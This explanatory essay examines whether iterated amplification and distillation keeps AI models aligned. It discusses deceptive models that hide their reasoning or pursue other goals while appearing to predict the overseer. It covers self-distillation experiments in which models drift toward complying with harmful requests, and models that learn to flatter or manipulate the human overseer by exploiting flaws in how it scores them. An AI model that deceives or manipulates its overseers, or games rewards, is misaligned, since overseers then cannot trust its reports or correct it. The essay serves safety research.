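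No single answer in that exchange is wrong, so checking the copies one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. Christiano concluded that H can't rely on being sensible and has to know which combinations of questions are dangerous. He thought a very careful person might manage this already, but he mainly hoped that researchers would come to understand the problem better. He also worried that ideas might spread through a large group because they are good at spreading. He thought safeguards applied to whole groups could probably deal with that, including combining several copies so that one bad copy can't decide the outcome.

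### What can go wrong in the copying

Yudkowsky found imitation the most interesting part of IDA. An exact copy of a good person's behaviour has that person's good qualities and nothing else, whereas training on a score gives no such assurance. Suppose a developer rewards a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's cube. The developer can easily test whether a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

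No copy will be exact, so it matters how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky worried about a copy that people merely couldn't tell from the original, because it could contain anything people can't detect. He wasn't worried about one that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. He also thought that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shūsaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A model able to imitate people faithfully might therefore be dangerously capable before IDA had done anything to make it safe.

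Yudkowsky and Christiano had earlier discussed training about a million predictors, comparing their answers, and checking with a real person wherever they disagreed, to weed out the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would take a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that this would rule the method out, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown probably would too. By 2018 he had also given up on perfect imitation. He hoped instead that a more capable overseer could inspect the weaker model's reasoning, and that researchers could learn to find the situations in which a model would behave badly. If either proved impossible, he said, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

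Ordinary mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. In the shuffling example, suppose X wrongly believes that two shuffles take item 1 to position 2. Asked about four shuffles, the team gets 2 from the first call and 1 from the second, so it answers 1 instead of 8. X then learns this answer as correct. In the 2018 puzzles such an error would tend to fade, because H could work out two shuffles without help and kept supplying the right answer. If a model underestimates how many people will use a night bus, H can't work out the right number in the same way, and later models may inherit the error.

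Random mistakes matter less than shared misconceptions, because a model that learns from many examples tends to learn the pattern and ignore the noise. Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whom Christiano funded to study overseer failures in IDA, found that a tiny version of X became more reliable than the team that trained it. He warned that he learned little from such small experiments on easy tasks, and he left the field in 2020.

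A model may also learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger uses the term "inner alignment" for the question of whether a model is really trying to do what it was trained to do. One model might predict the team's answers because that is its only goal, while another might have a different goal and predict them well because it expects that to keep it in use. Both would give identical answers during training, so H can't tell from the answers alone which kind of model has become the new assistant.

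Hubinger considered having the team inspect each new model with tools that show how it works internally. The team has an advantage because it is at least as capable as anything the model has learned to imitate. But a model can become more capable than the team by finding a more efficient way to do what the team does, and a deceptive model may have begun hiding its reasoning before the inspection. Training the model throughout to pass inspection might stop deception from starting, but it might also produce models that pass without being safe.

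### Drift in models that teach themselves

An experiment from October 2026 shows that behaviour can get steadily worse over rounds of distillation even when the process starts with safe answers. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied a method in which a model is its own teacher. The teacher is the model with some extra text f in front of it, and the student is the same model without that text. For a question x and the part y of an answer already written, training reduces

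KL( π(next word | x, y) ‖ π(next word | x, f, y) )

at each word. Here π stands for the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student thus learns to answer as it would have answered with the extra text, and then becomes the next teacher. This is a loop of amplification and distillation in which a piece of text takes the place of the person.

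The researchers trained on 20 harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely. The extra text was sometimes just the word "Excellent". They then tested the models on 440 other harmful requests. When the teacher wrote the practice answers, the share of requests complied with rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4, measured at the stage of training when the models scored worst on safety. The models did as well as before on mathematics and on following instructions, so tests of ability wouldn't have revealed the change.

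Feedback that sounded more natural had a similar effect. When a simulated user praised Qwen3's refusals, compliance rose to as much as 64 per cent. Larger models generally drifted further. Randomly chosen harmless questions caused no drift, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found particular harmless questions that did. When the extra text was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

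*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a related loss of safety in a coding model that trained itself. The model behaved safely in 63.5 per cent of tests after learning by trial and error on problems it had set itself. A version trained by copying did so in 52.25 per cent. Bad training examples did not seem to be the cause.

Neither experiment tests IDA, because no person took part in the rounds and replying "Excellent" doesn't catch mistakes. An attentive H would probably notice if the assistant started giving out instructions for weapons, but would find it much harder to notice a gradual change in how it slants its reports. The results do weaken the idea that imitation is safe as long as the answers being imitated look fine.

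### How small failures add up

Suppose that each round preserves alignment with a probability of 99 per cent and that the rounds are independent. The chance that alignment survives 50 rounds is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

or about 61 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance after 50 rounds, each round would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. This puts developers in a bind, as a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out. Small steps keep the overseer close to the model it is judging, but they require more rounds, and every round is another chance to fail. Large steps mean fewer rounds and a weaker overseer relative to the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated that oversight by a chain of models works less often as the gap in ability widens.

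Christiano answered in his essay on corrigibility that alignment is like a broad basin, in which anything that starts near the middle rolls back towards it, so one slip need not be permanent. A corrigible model with a flaw helps its overseers find the flaw and fix it in the next version.

The arithmetic changes a good deal if he is right. Say that a sound model still has a 1 per cent chance of producing a flawed successor, but a flawed model now has a 9 per cent chance of being repaired in the next round. The chance that the model is sound then settles at

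0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9

and stays there however many rounds follow. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show what the disagreement turns on. If flaws are honest mistakes, repair is likely and the number of rounds hardly matters. If the flaw is that the model has learned to mislead its overseer, the chance of repair may be close to zero, and the 61 per cent figure returns. In a later forum exchange, one optimist added that a new model is less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so the overseer has time to set its values early. That helps if the values stay put once the model has overtaken the overseer.

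### What became of the proposal

Interest in IDA was highest at the start. The discussion site LessWrong lists 63 posts under *Iterated Amplification*, 35 of them from 2018 and 2019 and only six from 2023 or later. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. By his 2021 AXRP interview, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, where he was looking for ways to align future systems with human interests.

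Nobody appears to have published a run of the full loop with people as overseers on realistic tasks. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper on combining human and machine judgement, still listed iterated amplification among methods proposed but not yet evaluated on such tasks. Wu and colleagues' work on summarising books came closest. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) gives one likely reason, that people find it hard to break up complex tasks at scale, and suggests training reasoning models to do it for them.

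Researchers still pursue the broader aim, now called amplified or scalable oversight. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the goal as a training signal as good as one from a person who understood all the model's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect. Candidate methods include IDA, debate between models, and AI critics that point out errors.

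Splitting a task can also defeat the purpose of overseeing it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks drew out what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An IDA team would have to solve the same problem to notice that one of its copies was manipulating H.

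Some people now use the name "IDA" for self-improvement more generally. The company Deep Cogito released a family of language models in April 2025 and said it had trained them with IDA, which its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes as an alignment strategy based on "iterative self-improvement". VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models* explains that the method gives a model more computing power to find better solutions, then trains the improved reasoning into the model itself. By July the company had extended the approach to a model with 671 billion parameters, according to its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025). The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* also uses "IDA" for a general method of self-improvement and imagines it bringing huge returns in early 2027. The review *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports* disputes the evidence the scenario cites.

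As in Christiano's loop, these methods give a model extra help to produce better answers, then train the next version to give those answers without the help. But the help comes from longer computation or added text, and no person (H) has to split the questions and weigh the answers. Without H, the safety argument loses its first premise, and the alignment of later models depends on what the starting model had already learned about what people want.

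## How information about people gets into the model

Besides helping a model manipulate its overseer, information about people makes the overseer's checks less reliable, as Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models*. If a system that knows nothing about its judges designs a transit network and they like it, their approval is good evidence that the network would work. If the system knows what its judges tend to like, the design may please them for that reason alone, so their approval is weaker evidence. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, modelling people increases the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them.

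### Counting the bits

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If B is some fact about the overseer and Y is the model's output, then

I(B; Y) = U(B) − U(B | Y)

U(B) is the uncertainty about B before you know Y, and U(B | Y) is the average uncertainty afterwards. (The usual symbol for uncertainty, or entropy, is H, but in IDA H stands for the person.) If B takes values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then U(B) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

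Say that when two options look equally good, H always picks the one listed first or always picks the one listed second, and that the two habits are equally common. There is then one bit of uncertainty about H's quirk. After training, the model puts the option it favours in the place that suits the quirk 90 per cent of the time. Someone who sees where the model put it is left with

U(B | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

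so the output carries about 0.53 bits about the quirk. That is well short of 0.9 because a source that is wrong one time in ten leaves a good deal of doubt.

A model trained only on transistor measurements would match the quirk half the time by chance, and its output would carry no information about the quirk. A model that always matched would carry one bit, and so would a model that always chose the wrong place, since anyone could work out the quirk from its mistakes. Mutual information therefore measures how much someone could learn about H from the model, but not whether the model uses that information for or against H.

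### Where the information comes from

Some of the information comes from the task itself. A system can hardly design a transit network, for example, without learning when people travel and what they will tolerate. *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever set them, especially if the puzzles represent problems people care about.

When the model learns by imitation, H's own answers are another source of information about people. If H tends to stop asking questions once an answer includes a precise figure, a model that has learned this will predict H better than one that hasn't. H′, the stand-in for H, has little to learn besides how H behaves.

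Feedback can also carry information about H, and how much depends on what H judges. With outcome feedback, H judges only the result, such as whether a circuit works, and anyone else who tested the circuit would reach the same verdict. With process feedback, H also judges how the model reached the result, including whether a step was sensible and whether an explanation was clear enough. Two careful engineers could disagree about both, so these judgments carry more information about H.

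The largest source of this information today is probably pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text before anyone trains it for a particular job. People wrote most of that text, and in much of it they argue, advertise, flatter or apologise. In Cotra's description of IDA, the model starts out random, so H would be its main source of information about people, but a developer running IDA now would almost certainly start from a pretrained model.

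### What Garrabrant and Shah said about it

Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Shah, then at DeepMind, discussed these sources on 28 February 2021. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. He said a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, not on where the feedback comes from. Since IDA is a source of feedback, developers could use it to build a system that was superb at physics but didn't know much about people and wasn't trying to manipulate them.

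Garrabrant began with a case that favoured Shah. Perhaps people have a knack for making decisions that isn't especially human, but they can't write it down as code. IDA could then pass on the knack without passing on much about the people who have it. The same might be true of solving differential equations. But he thought people also have to oversee the system, whatever the task is, and he suspected that oversight draws on "the richness of being human" even when the task doesn't.

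Shah accepted this and restated it in terms of results and process. He said feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on process can't be if every correct way of giving it depends on human judgement. He noted that developers could run IDA without process feedback, by having people write down only results or by using an automatic score. Neither he nor Garrabrant was keen on that version, because they thought it lost the point of the method.

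Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the amount of information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. For sales or marketing, he guessed the increase would be perhaps 1 per cent, because the task already requires so much knowledge of people. Garrabrant agreed that the change in mutual information would be small for sales or marketing, but still felt that process feedback brought a system somewhat closer to manipulation.

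Shah's two figures are proportions, and the absolute amounts could be quite different. If a physics system would pick up 1,000 bits about people without process feedback and a marketing system ten million, process feedback would add 9,000 bits to the physics system and 100,000 to the marketing system. It also matters who the bits are about. A model wouldn't learn which parts of a report H skips from knowing how shoppers respond to discounts, but it might learn this from H's feedback. This gives some support to Garrabrant's feeling, even if Shah's 1 per cent is right.

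Shah and Garrabrant also differed over how much a system needs to learn from people. Shah thought a system could learn to reason far more easily from people than through something like evolution, and he described IDA as the extreme case, in which the system gets a great many bits of information from humans. Garrabrant doubted that knowing how people actually make decisions is much more useful than knowing their ideas about how decisions should be made. If he is right, H could teach the model a good method without teaching it much about H.

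### Would it work with aliens?

In the discussion afterwards, Garrabrant said he thought the best version of IDA should work about as well if "well-intentioned aliens" took the place of people during training. A capable alien could also split problems and combine the answers. Users of the finished system would decide what to ask it for, so most of the human values would come from them and only the basics from H.

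The test separates tasks quite well. The puzzles in the 2018 experiment pass it easily, since a short program took H's place. An alien could also help find a fault in a circuit. The transit comparison is harder, because an alien wouldn't know how much a night bus means to a hospital cleaner. For social problems like this one, Garrabrant suggested letting people answer factual questions about society while the aliens did all the splitting. He was less sure of this and said he might be wrong.

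Donald Hobson, who was in the audience, objected that the aliens wouldn't know English, which IDA picks up from the people in it. He added that people also supply assumptions too obvious to mention. For example, a human helper asked for two strawberries on a plate assumes that the world should still exist afterwards. Garrabrant accepted that this was part of what people contribute, but not all of it.

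Hobson's other objection was about side channels, which are ways that information gets out without anyone meaning to send it. Even people who only solve equations will reveal something about themselves. They may prefer one method to another, tend to make the same mistake with minus signs, or check less carefully towards the end of the day. A model that learns to copy their work could learn these habits too.

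Garrabrant agreed that side channels would be a worry in the limit, but hoped that developers could get something very useful out of IDA before they mattered. The system might be able to monitor itself for side channels. He also wanted the people to follow strict procedures, which would leave less room for personal habits. That should help with tasks like solving equations. But a procedure strict enough to hide H's habits also leaves little room for H's judgement, which is the reason to involve a person in a task like choosing a transit system. Garrabrant suspected that neither he nor Shah had described Christiano's proposal in its strongest form.

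### Why mutual information is a poor meter

If mutual information were easy to measure, developers could use it to track how much a model learned about H in each round. Garrabrant said only that a good check would have something in common with mutual information, and several reasons came up in the discussion why it wouldn't work without changes.

It counts harmless facts that the model and H happen to share. Suppose a transistor is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that H and the model each test it and report correctly. Their reports always agree, so the model's report carries one bit about H's. Yet the model has learned about a transistor and nothing about H. Hobson suggested correcting for this by conditioning on physics and other background facts. If Z stands for those facts, the corrected measure is

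I(B; Y | Z) = U(B | Z) − U(B | Y, Z)

Once you know the state of the transistor, you know what both reports will be, so both terms on the right are zero and the spurious bit disappears.

Charlie Steiner, another participant, observed that the answer also depends on a probability distribution that somebody has to choose. The figure of 0.53 bits in the earlier example is based on the two habits being equally common. If 99 per cent of people pick the first option, there are only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about H's habit, and a model can't contain more information about it than that, even if it matches H every time. A weakness that nearly everyone shares therefore adds very little to the measured information, although it is just as useful to a manipulator as a rare one and easier to find. Conditioning on background facts makes this worse if those facts include general psychology.

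Garrabrant called mutual information intractable as well. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ran into one form of the problem when they tried to measure how much a model retains about its training data. Mutual information is defined over many possible datasets and models, but researchers have only one of each and can't work out a distribution from a single sample.

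Morris and colleagues used a measure based on compression. The better a model predicts a piece of text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text with the model's help. An outcome that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They compared the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge, and counted only the additional bits that the trained model saved.

A developer could try the same thing on an overseer. Take a record of 100 of H's choices. A reference model that has never seen H's work gives each choice a probability of one half, so the record takes 100 bits. The model trained on H gives 90 of the choices a probability of 0.9 and is wrong about the other ten, to which it gives 0.1. The record then takes

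90 × 0.152 + 10 × 3.322 ≈ 47 bits

The saving is 53 bits, or 0.53 per choice, as before. One could calculate this in practice, but doing so requires a reference model that contains information about people in general and none about H. The calculation also detects only information that affects the model's predictions.

Mutual information also ignores how much computing it takes to use the information. Suppose an encrypted copy of H's diary is stored with its key, but recovering the key would take a thousand years of calculation. By the formula, the stored data still contains everything in the diary. Conversely, learning the result of a fixed calculation provides no information by this measure, even if nobody has done the calculation yet, because the result isn't random and so in principle there is no uncertainty to reduce. Garrabrant thought he wanted some kind of "logical mutual information",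 but said that nobody had yet worked out what that would be.

*Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) tried to measure information by how much a predictor with limited time changes its guess about one calculation when it is given the result of another. Let X and Y be two hard, unrelated calculations that each come out as 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 if their results differ and 0 if they match. In ordinary information theory, if X and Y are two fair coins, learning Y alone gives no information about Z. But a predictor with limited time that is given Y can spend all its effort on X and might become 80 per cent sure of Z, which the logical version counts as information.

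One hoped-for use of the measure was to limit how well a system could model something, such as a person, while it kept learning about everything else. TsviBT concluded that this wouldn't work as stated, because the measure relies on the predictor being ignorant. If the predictor can do the whole calculation itself, nothing counts as informative. As a system's store of knowledge grows, the predictor needs more time to process it, and eventually that is enough time to do the calculation outright. The post *Logical Correlation* offers a tentative formula that compares the outputs of two programs and then works backwards through their steps. It is hard to see how to apply that to a neural network and a person, whose steps don't obviously correspond.

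### How much IDA would add to a pretrained model

Rough figures suggest that, measured in bits alone, H's contribution would be tiny next to what a language model already holds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates that the model has about three bits of space for each token. That counts all the space the parameters take up. Morris and colleagues found that models of up to 1.5 billion parameters could store only about 3.6 bits in each. If that held for GPT-4, it could store

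3.6 × 10¹² bits

Reward training supplies far less information. When the only feedback on an attempt is whether it succeeded, each attempt provides at most about one bit, however long it was. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through such rewards, received about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. That is roughly 700,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-4, though the comparison is between two different models.

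Imitation supplies more information than yes-or-no verdicts, because the model can learn from each word of the example. The most demanding task in the 2018 experiment needed 24,000 calls to H. If a person answered each call with a yes-or-no verdict, the verdicts would contain at most 24,000 bits. If the person instead wrote 200 words each time, at perhaps three bits a word, the answers would contain about 14 million bits, most of them about the subject of the question.

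A few bits of information can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a common argument that reward training imparts so little information that it can only bring out behaviour already present in the model. It also describes the success of reward training as puzzling. Bringing out existing behaviour would be enough to produce manipulation. A model that has read thousands of examples of flattery can already flatter, so training only has to provide a hint that flattery works on H.

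### How well current models persuade

Persuasion experiments are a better guide than bit counts to what models can already do with their knowledge of people. They measure honest and dishonest influence together, so their results are a loose upper limit on manipulation in the settings they cover.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how much each group of humans shifted participants' ratings, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

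| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | Further shift by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, and the best could win £1,000. When 43 of them came back after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

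The AI's lead seems to come from the length and speed of its messages rather than a subtle understanding of the listener. The AI wrote 294 words per message and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing which partners made things up. That is more worrying than the AI's lead for an overseer who reads long reports from a model.

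In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

So far, giving models information about the person they are talking to has made them only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Some of the models had information about the participant, such as an initial opinion, a written explanation of it, and personal details like age and party. This increased the shift in opinion by an average of 0.43 points. Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations, which is a form of imitation, had no clear effect on open models. Having a second model choose the most persuasive of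 at least twelve possible replies added 2.32 points. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence, instead of simply telling it to be persuasive, added 2.29 points. Where such methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

Models can also use some plainly manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues studied Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or a false promise, when the researchers told it to use such cues. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8 per cent still did. Using more cues did not reliably make the model more successful. On public policy, it changed people's minds about as often without instructions to manipulate as with them.

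In all these experiments, people sat down to talk about a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, and after four weeks assigned some of them to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

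The hidden version had few chances to persuade people, because it raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned. Even among users who saw it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users of the hidden version were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them.

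Unlike these users, an overseer in IDA asks the model about the task on purpose and has to rely on the answers, so a manipulative model would already have the opportunity to slant them. In a smaller test that comes closer to H's position, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced account and others a favourable one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Unlike H, those participants weren't looking for mistakes and had no other copies of the model to check the answers with.

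IDA is therefore unlikely to be what teaches a model to sway people in general. It could teach the model about H, and the small benefit of personal details in political conversations may not predict how much that knowledge would help the model influence H. A model can learn little about which errors a participant overlooks from the participant's age and party. It could learn a lot about which errors H overlooks from H's verdicts on thousands of answers, and none of these experiments gave a model comparable data.

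## When training rewards manipulating the overseer

A model that knows which errors H overlooks might use that knowledge to correct them, or to get bad answers past H. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a patient agrees to anything she calls routine can predict what he will say, and could get him to sign almost anything. A hospital that pays her for each signed consent form gives her a reason to do it.

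In IDA too, predicting H, being able to manipulate H and being rewarded for manipulating H are separate. A model can predict H if it can work out how H would react to an answer. It can manipulate H if it can find an answer that exploits a weakness in H's reasoning to get the reaction the model needs. Training rewards manipulation if it makes the model give such answers more often.

A model that predicts H well has most of the ability it needs to manipulate H. If it can estimate how H would score any answer, it can draft a thousand answers and submit the one with the highest estimate. If H has a weakness, that answer will often exploit it. But a model that predicts H equally well may never produce such an answer if nothing makes it search for high scores.

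### Matching a moving target

Garrabrant and Shah argued about this in a forum thread before their recorded conversation. Shah wanted developers to avoid giving models strong incentives to learn to manipulate people, for example by using AI mainly for science and manufacturing rather than marketing. He saw no conflict between this and IDA. Garrabrant disagreed and tried to explain why in a reply he called an unedited stream of thought.

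He considered a model that further rounds of IDA would no longer change:

X = Amplify^H(X)

Such an X, called a fixed point, gives the same answers on its own as H does when working with copies of it. Because X appears on both sides, there are two ways to reduce the difference between them. You can change the X on the left so that it better predicts the team's answers, or change the X on the right, which changes the output H receives from the copies and therefore what H answers.

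Suppose H has to decide whether a city should build a tram line. After a balanced report from the copies, H says yes 70 per cent of the time and X can't predict when, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about H's answer. After a one-sided report, H says yes 99 per cent of the time, which leaves only 0.08 bits. A procedure that graded X on predicting H, and could adjust both sides of the equation, would favour the one-sided report because it makes H easier to predict. Garrabrant thought that optimising directly for a fixed point would reward manipulation in this way.

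IDA changes only the X on the left. In each round, the old copies write the reports. Training treats those reports as fixed and moves the new model towards whatever H answered after reading them, so it doesn't reward a one-sided report for making H predictable. Garrabrant described this in terms of gradients, which a training program uses to work out how to change each number in a model to reduce its error. In IDA, the gradient passes through the first X but not the second.

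He suspected some of the pressure might return over many rounds, though perhaps much less of it. He admitted being confused about how aiming at a moving target differs from aiming at a fixed point.

The pressure could return through a habit that reproduces itself. Suppose 1 per cent of the copies' reports are one-sided, and reading them makes H's team write more one-sided reports. If the share grows by a tenth each round, it reaches about 10 per cent after 24 rounds, although no gradient ever rewarded one-sidedness. If H reads slightly more carefully and corrects enough of the reports for the share to shrink by a tenth each round instead, it falls below 0.1 per cent over the same period.

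Developers could also restore the pressure to manipulate H by selecting among training runs. If they complete ten runs of IDA and keep the one whose model predicted H best, they may be choosing the run in which H became most predictable.

### Shah's test

Shah asked Garrabrant whether the models in the 2018 experiments, where a hand-written program stood in for H, had any incentive to manipulate that program. If they had none, a person could replace the program and give identical feedback. Every training example would then be the same, so training would produce the same model. Shah wanted to know what an "internal" incentive to manipulate the person could be if it made no difference to the result. If Garrabrant thought the models did have an incentive to manipulate the program, Shah would ask why the same wasn't true of every system that learns from feedback, whether from a person or a program.

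Garrabrant answered that replacing the program with a person who gave the same feedback would make no difference in practice. The program in those experiments couldn't be manipulated, so no gradient pointed towards manipulating it, and the replacement wouldn't create one. He made an exception for a model that knew or guessed that it was now dealing with a person. Such a model might ignore its training and turn on that person, but he thought that people would probably have lost already by then. He still felt that there was "some weird counterfactual incentive" to manipulate the program, but couldn't say what that meant.

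Shah replied that such incentives exist in any situation and don't matter, because nothing in training activates them. He said the argument was weaker where real people were involved.

I think it is weaker because a real H wouldn't give identical feedback.

The hand-written program responded only to the content of a subanswer, but a person also responds to its wording, such as how flattering or confident it sounds. Once H's feedback varies with how an answer sounds, that variation can influence training, and its effect depends on whether the model learns by imitation or for reward.

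Garrabrant said he would change his mind if someone showed him either that IDA doesn't require a model to predict people in general, or that predicting people is different enough from manipulating them. He thought that predicting a person across a wide range of inputs was very similar to manipulating that person, so a model could get practice at manipulation even if IDA never rewarded it.

Shah didn't fully claim either of these. He accepted that many of the same skills are useful for both and, as in the later conversation, thought the need to predict people varied with the task. He also thought no method could make knowledge of people completely useless to a model, since a model can learn something even from the fact that people decided to build it.

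### Copying a flaw and searching for one

The choice between imitation and reward matters most when H approves of answers that H would rarely write. Suppose that, when asked about a plan H likes, the team writes an honest answer 98 per cent of the time and a flattering, wrong one 2 per cent of the time. When the team scores other people's answers, it gives the honest one 0.8 and the flattering one 0.9. H seldom thinks of the flattering argument but finds it convincing when reading it.

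A perfect imitator flatters H 2 per cent of the time. Its average score is

0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

A model trained to maximise its score flatters H every time and gets 0.9, even though this lapse was rare before training. A model trained to imitate the same flawed overseer reproduces the flaw only as often as it already occurred.

Wei Dai raised this worry when Ought and Christiano were moving towards using reward to train the distillation step. If the overseer's scoring has a flaw, a model that learns by trial and error will eventually stumble on an answer that exploits it, and training will then make that answer more likely. Dai suspected that experiments had mostly avoided the problem because they used too little computation to find such flaws.

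A model can learn to manipulate its overseer without intending to. Dai pointed out to Hubinger that a model might be thinking about something unrelated to deception and happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training would reinforce that way of thinking because it scored well. Hubinger expected training to change a model slowly enough for an overseer built from an earlier version to notice an attack developing. Dai answered that the model and the overseer are both weak in the early rounds, so even a moderately powerful training process might overcome them. Hubinger was more reluctant than Christiano to give up imitation.

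Christiano's practical reason for wanting reward was that, after enough rounds, the team will be able to do things that the model can't learn to copy. For example, the team might write sound proofs of a hundred steps when the model can manage only thirty. The closest imitation may be the first thirty steps of a long proof, which is useless. A model that learns from reward could find a shorter argument of its own. Another participant suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder as the model improves.

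Christiano offered two replies to Dai. One was to let the model seek a high score but keep it close to an imitation of the team. Training could subtract a penalty from the score,

average score − β × KL(model, imitator)

where KL is again the distance between two models' probabilities, and β sets how much that distance costs. In the example, the best the model can do is to flatter with odds of

(0.02 / 0.98) × e^(0.1/β)

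The model could instead quantilize, which means picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of the answers an imitator would produce rather than always taking the best one. The table shows the results for a few settings.

| How the model answers | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Imitates the team | 2% |
| Draws from the top-scoring half of the imitator's answers | 4% |
| Seeks a high score with a heavy penalty (β = 0.1) | 5% |
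| Draws from the top-scoring tenth | 20% |
| Seeks a high score with a light penalty (β = 0.02) | 75% |
| Seeks a high score with no limit | 100% |

These methods limit the problem by giving up much of the improvement that was the reason to use reward. Christiano called them tricky but maybe helpful.

His other reply was that developers have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway. To compete with other systems, an AI has to be able to consider many answers and choose the one it rates highest, even after training, and the same flaws then do the same damage. If a perfect imitator drafts ten answers and the team picks the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one draft is flattering, and so wins, is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With a hundred drafts, it is 87 per cent.

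Dai thought that such a search was still safer than reward training. The team knows what the question is, so it can decide how many drafts to consider and avoid the kinds that tend to mislead it. In reward training, the developers choose limits in advance, and the same limits apply to every question. Dai's argument seems right, but it relies on the team knowing where its weaknesses are. Christiano hoped to remove those weaknesses, partly by limiting what reaches the human.

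### Ability without incentive

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI rated several training methods on a similar distinction. It assumed that each method uses a flawed "helper" model to train or check a main model, then judged how much ability and incentive the main model would have to exploit the helper.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
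|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Ordinary imitation | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| IDA with imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools used only to audit a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

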